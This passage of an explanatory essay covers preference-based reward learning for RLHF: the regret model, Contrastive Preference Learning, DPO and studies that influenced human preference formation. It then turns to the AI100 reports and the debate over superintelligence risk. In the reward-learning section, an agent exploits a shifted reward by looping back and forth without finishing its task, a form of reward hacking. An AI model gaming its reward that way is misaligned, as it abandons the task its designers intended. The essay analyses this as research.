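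On the grid, the optimal advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards can't get a return above 0, and it gets 0 only by taking an optimal action every time. The same argument works in any task, because the best action in every state has an advantage of exactly 0. The mistake therefore leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever discount factor the agent uses. It also speeds up learning, because it amounts to the safe form of reward shaping with V* as the hint, so the agent sees at once whether an action was good.

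It also makes most of the RL unnecessary, because the agent could take the action with the highest advantage in each state, much as TAMER takes the action with the highest predicted praise.

Problems arise when errors in the learned values mean that the best action no longer has a value of exactly 0. Choices between segments of equal length don't determine the overall level of the function, as in the example of the added constant. Suppose that training adds 1.5 to every value on the grid. A step towards the goal now earns 1.5 and a step back earns -0.5, so the robot can earn 1 each time it goes back and forth, and it never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the agent has the opposite bias and ends the run even when it would do better to continue. This shift doesn't affect an agent that just takes the highest-valued action, because adding a constant doesn't change which action is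 highest.

Knox and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent in 1,080 runs on small grids, with artificial preferences generated by the regret model. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of them the total reward of the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. They reduced the error by letting segments continue past the end of a run, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, which gives the learned function a fixed reference point. This moved the highest values closer to 0, but not all the way. They warned that a bias for or against ending the run remained common, so the mistake is still unsafe, though less harmful than it sounds.

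### A different reading of language-model training

Knox and colleagues applied the same argument to the fine-tuning of language models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. They describe the state as the conversation so far and the action as a whole response. A person compares two responses to the same prompt, so each segment is one step long. Developers fit a reward function to these choices and train the model to maximize the reward for each response separately, as though the conversation ended there, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.

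That is a strange way to treat a reward function in a conversation with several turns, because a clarifying question, for example, may be of little use in itself but lead to a much better answer on the next turn. If the learned function measures only immediate reward, training should add up rewards over the whole conversation. If it measures optimal advantage, the person has already taken later turns into account, and choosing the response with the highest value is correct. Developers can run the same code under either reading. The difference matters when they want to train a model on the long-term results of a conversation, since adding up advantages as though they were rewards brings back the problem with errors.

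This reading makes the standard method more coherent, but the paper has no experiments on language models. The evidence for the regret model comes from people watching a van on a grid, and someone who compares two chatbot responses may not think about the next turn.

### Learning a policy directly

If preferences already show which actions are best, a method can skip the reward function. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm, with Knox but not Stone among the authors. They used a version of RL that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random. In this version, the optimal advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy gives it:

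A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

Here π* is the optimal policy and α sets the weight given to randomness. Substituting this into the regret model leaves a formula that contains only the policy. Training then raises the probability of the actions in preferred segments relative to those in rejected ones, without a reward function or RL. Hejna and colleagues proved that the method finds the optimal policy if people follow the regret model and supply unlimited preferences. They also showed that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular way to fine-tune language models, is the special case in which both segments are one step long and start from the same state.

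Hejna and colleagues tested their method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. With one comparison for every two segments, it beat a strong method based on a learned reward function on five of the six when the robot received exact positions. When the robot learned from images, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks, though the new one trained 1.6 times faster with less than a quarter of the parameters. The preferences in these tests were artificial and designed to follow regret, so the tests show that the algorithm works when its assumption holds. Results with human preferences were mixed. On four simulated walking and hopping tasks, with only 100 or 500 preferences each, the method was clearly best on one, about tied for best on another and clearly worst on a third. Hejna and colleagues suspected that the preferences for the task where it did worst came from one person following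 a planned rule.

### Fitting people to the model

All of this work looks for a formula that describes how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), including Stone, instead tried to get people to choose as a given formula predicts. They wanted to change how people turned their values into choices, without changing the values themselves. They tried three approaches in the delivery game.

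The first was to show people the partial return or regret of each segment as they chose. With about 40 people in each group, both versions moved choices significantly towards the intended model. A real project couldn't do this, because calculating either value requires the reward function that the project is meant to learn.

The second was to teach people to calculate either partial return or regret. This also worked for both models, with ten people per group. When people then applied the lesson to a new game with a spaceship, training in partial return still had a significant effect, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the calculation tired people out. They also note that untrained people in the new game were already closer to the regret model than trained people were to partial return, so there was less room to improve.

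The third and easiest was to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people significantly towards partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had only a small, non-significant effect in the direction of regret. Each group had only nine people.

A further version added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, which finally separated good decisions from good luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used it to compare regret with a model in which people judge how much a segment improved the van's prospects, luck included. Neither reworded question moved people significantly towards its intended model. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it moved people significantly towards regret.

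Closer conformity to a preference model didn't always produce better reward functions. People trained in partial return followed it closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices did comparatively badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's problems with identifiability. They suggest collecting both kinds of judgement, since partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, and regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. The experiments show that a change of wording can alter preferences, which makes it hard to treat them as raw facts about what people want. The experiments also relied on a reward function that everyone had been taught. Without one, a developer would struggle to tell whether training had made people's choices clearer or had changed their values.

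### Which future do people imagine?

Several later papers also assume that people look beyond the end of a segment, but differ on what people expect to happen next. The regret model assumes that the agent will act optimally from then on. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) instead use the person's own beliefs about future reward, and show that an agent can infer the person's goals even if those beliefs are wrong. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object that people may not know the optimal policy and so can't estimate regret. In their model, people judge a segment by its partial return plus a rough guess of how well the agent will do if it keeps acting as before.

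*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of the optimal advantage. A robot on a grid might step towards the goal but always turn back before reaching it. The step has an optimal advantage of 0, the best possible score, because the calculation assumes perfect play afterwards. Cho and colleagues define regret using what the robot will actually do, so the same step scores badly. The difference matters when a dataset mixes behaviour from good and bad agents, because a learner that assumes they all played perfectly may attribute the bad results to chance. Cho and colleagues therefore record which policy produced each segment, which improved learning on simulated robot tasks.

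This criticism is sound as a point about definitions, but which future a person has in mind is an empirical question. The delivery study doesn't answer it, since the study compared regret only with partial return. Assmus and colleagues tested their method on robot control and on fine-tuning a language model, and it beat three other algorithms in most settings. But those tests compared training methods, so they don't show which formula best describes people.

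Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to use regret in language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They treat each step of a model's reasoning as an action and adapt the version of regret that accounts for which model wrote the text. On small Qwen3 models, their method beat DPO on most tests. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of response quality, was 37%, compared with 24% for DPO. It did not consistently beat KTO, which is based on a theory of human judgement in which losses weigh more than gains. With the 4-billion-parameter model, KTO won 63.9% of comparisons on another test, Arena-Hard, and the regret method won 60.1%.

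These results are encouraging for regret as a training objective but weak evidence about how people form preferences. The preference data for response quality was synthetic, and the data for mathematics marked correct solutions as better than incorrect ones. A real test would have people compare whole conversations, because partial return and regret are hard to tell apart when each segment is a single response. Hejna and colleagues knew of no such dataset in 2023, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, multi-turn comparisons were still not widely used in training.

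## The AI100 report of 2016 and its assessment of risk

Stone's research with Knox concerns single agents and the people who train them. In 2015 he took on the much broader question of how AI as a whole would affect people's lives. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) publishes a report about every five years. The first, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), presents the collective judgements of a 17-member panel, not Stone's alone.

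### Origin and charge

AI100 grew out of a panel on the long-term future of AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned the panel in 2008, when he was president of the AAAI, the field's oldest scientific society. The questions proved too large for one study, so Horvitz proposed a programme that would return to them for a century, and Stanford University accepted it in 2014, according to AI100.

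A standing committee oversees the project. Its first chair was Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz and Stone (2018) recall that the committee expected to have several years to prepare. Within months, public interest in AI grew so much that the committee drew up a far shorter schedule. It wrote the panel's charge and recruited Stone in the summer of 2015, and the panel started work that autumn. The members held online brainstorming sessions, drafted their sections in a single day in February 2016, met again in July and published on 1 September.

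Most of the 17 members were AI researchers, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. Erik Brynjolfsson brought expertise in economics and Ryan Calo in law. Fourteen members worked in the United States. Grosz and Stone concede that the rush left the panel less diverse in geography and field than they had wanted, as some readers pointed out.

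The committee asked the panel to identify likely advances over 15 years, their effects on daily life in cities, and the research, laws and policies needed to put them to good use. The committee had considered a report on one technology, such as machine learning, or on one application, such as healthcare. It chose cities because many technologies come together there, and North American cities because the panel didn't have time to cover the whole world. The panel picked eight areas of life: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment, and entertainment.

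The report left out military uses of AI because its charge was to focus on cities, though the committee stressed that these uses needed careful monitoring. The charge less clearly explains how the report treated general intelligence. The panel wrote about specialised systems and chose to give little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### The panel's view of risk

The panel's best-known finding is that there was "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel added that nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intent of their own, or was likely to in the near future. Elsewhere it went further, writing that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

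The panel's main reason was that AI systems were specialised. A program that drove a car could not fold laundry, and each new application took years of separate research. The panel knew of no approach that amounted to a general-purpose AI. It also expected AI to improve in small steps, with no life-changing product arriving "as a bolt from the blue". These are reasonable grounds for thinking a threat was not imminent in 2016. They are little help in judging whether superhuman machines are possible, and the panel gave no separate argument for its stronger claim about that.

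The panel also thought it unlikely that near-term systems would "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people". This wording makes danger depend on a machine's intent, but an agent can cause harm without intending it. The driving agents in the study of reward functions would have crashed because their designers had set the penalty too low. The panel came close to raising this problem in one passage on robotics, where it noted that a robot learning by trial and error must be able to explore without harming itself or others.

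The panel worried more about how people would use AI. It expected police forces to rely heavily on cameras, drones and software that predicts crime, which could put innocent people under surveillance. Bias in the data could affect decisions even when a program isn't given a person's race, because a postal code can stand in for it. The panel still thought careful use of AI might reduce discrimination overall, since a program is easier to audit than a person.

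The panel expected AI to take over some jobs entirely, such as driving taxis and trucks, but more often only particular tasks. It warned that the lost jobs would be easier to foresee than the new ones. It suggested that in the longer term AI could be thought of as a new way of creating wealth, and that everyone should have a share of that wealth. Otherwise, the gains might go mainly to people with access to large amounts of data and computing power.

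The report also raised a safety problem with partly automated cars. Drivers who come to trust the car pay less attention to the road, so they are least reliable when they need to intervene. The first death involving such a car became public shortly before the report appeared.

Finally, the panel counted fear of AI as a risk in itself. It argued that if society approached AI mainly with suspicion, the resulting missteps could slow development or drive it underground, and so hold up work on making AI safe. This argument is plausible if the dangers are small or well understood, but weaker if they are large and safety research needs time to catch up, because slower development then helps.

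### Policy

The panel wanted every level of government to acquire technical expertise in AI. It also called for more public and private money for research on fairness, security, privacy and social effects, and for removing obstacles to that research. One obstacle was that American laws on computer misuse and copyright left it unclear whether outsiders could legally take a company's system apart to test it. The panel wanted independent academics, government experts and journalists to be able to do so.

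The panel opposed regulating AI as a whole. It reasoned that AI has no clear definition and that the risks of a medical device differ from those of a car or a lending program, so each industry needs its own rules. At least sixteen American agencies already governed sectors that used AI. The panel called poorly informed regulation that stifled innovation "a tragic mistake". It pointed to privacy law as a model, where broad duties, transparency and real enforcement had led companies to build their own professional staff and standards.

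The case for separate rules for each industry is strong when each system has one use, but weaker for a model that can write software, give medical advice and look for security flaws. A fault in that model can affect all three uses, and no single industry's regulator is responsible for it.

### Reception and the dispute over superintelligence

The New York Times, the BBC, NPR and others covered the report. Grosz and Stone write that it helped shape a series of White House workshops and the reports that came out of them. Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak at the February 2017 announcement of a national AI strategy. The report's sentence about an imminent threat was easy to quote on its own, but without the pages on jobs, policing and bias, it makes the panel sound less concerned than it was.

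Later in September 2016, Etzioni published *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* in *MIT Technology Review*. He had asked fellows of the AAAI when they expected superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had done much to spread the worry that such an AI would threaten humanity. Eighty fellows answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

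Etzioni's best argument was that if over 90% of leading researchers think superintelligence is more than 25 years away or will never happen, it is a poor guide to present decisions, and alarm about it distracts from the good AI can do and from more immediate harms.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied in the same magazine in November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that the survey asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Someone can expect it in 30 years and still be very worried, particularly if learning to control it might take that long. They also rejected the complaint that such warnings overlook AI's benefits. Nuclear engineers who study meltdowns don't overlook the benefits of cheap electricity, and preventing meltdowns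 is part of securing those benefits.

Dafoe and Russell made the stronger argument in this exchange. Three quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence at some point, and Etzioni made a claim in his title about danger, which the survey had not measured. The survey is still useful evidence of how distant superintelligence seemed to senior researchers in 2016. The panel's own sentence has the same limit as the survey, because "imminent" refers to timing.

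### The reports of 2021 and 2026

Stone had become chair of the standing committee by the time the second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, came out in September 2021. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired its panel, which also had 17 members, almost half of them social scientists. The committee gave the panel 14 questions. In Stanford HAI's *New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Stone said he hoped later panels would answer them again.

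Littman's 2021 panel did not expect superintelligent machines to take over the world either. On nearer risks, Stone's 2016 panel had mostly written about what might go wrong by 2030, while Littman's could point to harm that had already occurred. Stone's panel had hoped that well-run prediction tools would make policing less biased. Littman's cited evidence that such systems had hurt communities of colour, and it warned of an "aura of neutrality" that leads people to accept a program's decisions as objective when the data behind them reflect past discrimination. It also named deliberate misuse, such as fake videos and bots that manipulate public debate. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021), Littman said that public conversation had moved from excitement about AI to concern about its fair and ethical use.

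The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, appeared on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the panel of 12, and Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto now chairs the standing committee. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's main findings, one of which marks a sharp change of tone: "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". The panel also named cybersecurity as an area where people abuse AI and where powerful systems might themselves cause harm. It thought the older ethical concerns needed more attention than before.

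### The forecasts in late 2026

The 2016 panel wrote about 2030, so some of its forecasts still have more than three years to run. In others it used words like "soon" and "near term", and ten years is long enough to judge those.

The panel wrote that "autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace." It expected people in cities to own fewer cars and live further from work, and traffic jams and parking problems to become obsolete. The panel was right that the technology would work but too optimistic about how fast it would spread. By 2021, self-driving cars were still not in widespread use. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, which shows that a car can cope with city traffic. But most people in a typical North American city still drive themselves, and the traffic jams remain.

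On employment, the 2016 report predicted that AI "will likely replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term". This prediction has held up fairly well for the economy as a whole. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, Wooldridge's panel found that AI's economic impact did not yet show up in macroeconomic data or company returns. Such figures could still hide losses in particular occupations. The 2016 panel did less well at predicting which work AI would disrupt. Its examples were taxi and truck driving, while the 2026 panel lists the creative industries, mathematics and software development, which people had believed were beyond AI's reach.

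The panel's largest error was about how general AI would become. It wrote that "each application requires years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". This was accurate in 2016, but the panel also based its outlook to 2030 on it. In 2018 Grosz and Stone still wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". Wooldridge now calls powerful general-purpose tools "an everyday reality, used by millions of people". The same kind of model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, without years of separate research for each.

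The 2016 panel also expected older methods to return as researchers ran into the limits of deep learning. Those methods have not returned in the way it expected, and the main advances of the past five years came from training with ever more data and computing power. Wooldridge's panel thinks this approach is now too expensive and short of good new data, and it expects smaller models, smarter algorithms and more time for reasoning to matter more.

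The prediction about machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" is harder to judge. AI agents can now work for hours on a software task and choose their own intermediate steps, which no system could do in 2016. A person still normally sets the task, so a strict reader could say that the goal is not the machine's own. On that reading the forecast still holds, but it is less reassuring, because an agent with access to real computer systems can do damage by carelessly pursuing a goal that a person gave it.

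Wooldridge's panel calls military AI "a transformative force in active conflicts". The 2016 report contains nothing comparable because its charge left the subject out, so the omission should not count as a missed forecast. It still matters to anyone who reads the report as a general assessment of AI risk, which a study of daily life in North American cities could not provide.

### Stone's own statements

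In a 2018 article, Stone and Grosz restated the panel's position under their own names. They considered some popular views of AI too pessimistic and others too optimistic, and argued that people wrongly assume that a machine that does one clever thing can also do related things.

In March 2023 Stone signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He told *Wired* that he did not agree with everything in the letter and was not personally concerned about existential dangers. He worried that developers had released GPT-4 before people had had time to learn how ChatGPT could be used and misused. His view of existential risk is close to what the panel wrote in 2016, but his support for slowing down is a clear change of emphasis, because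 the panel had treated a slowdown mainly as an obstacle to safety work.
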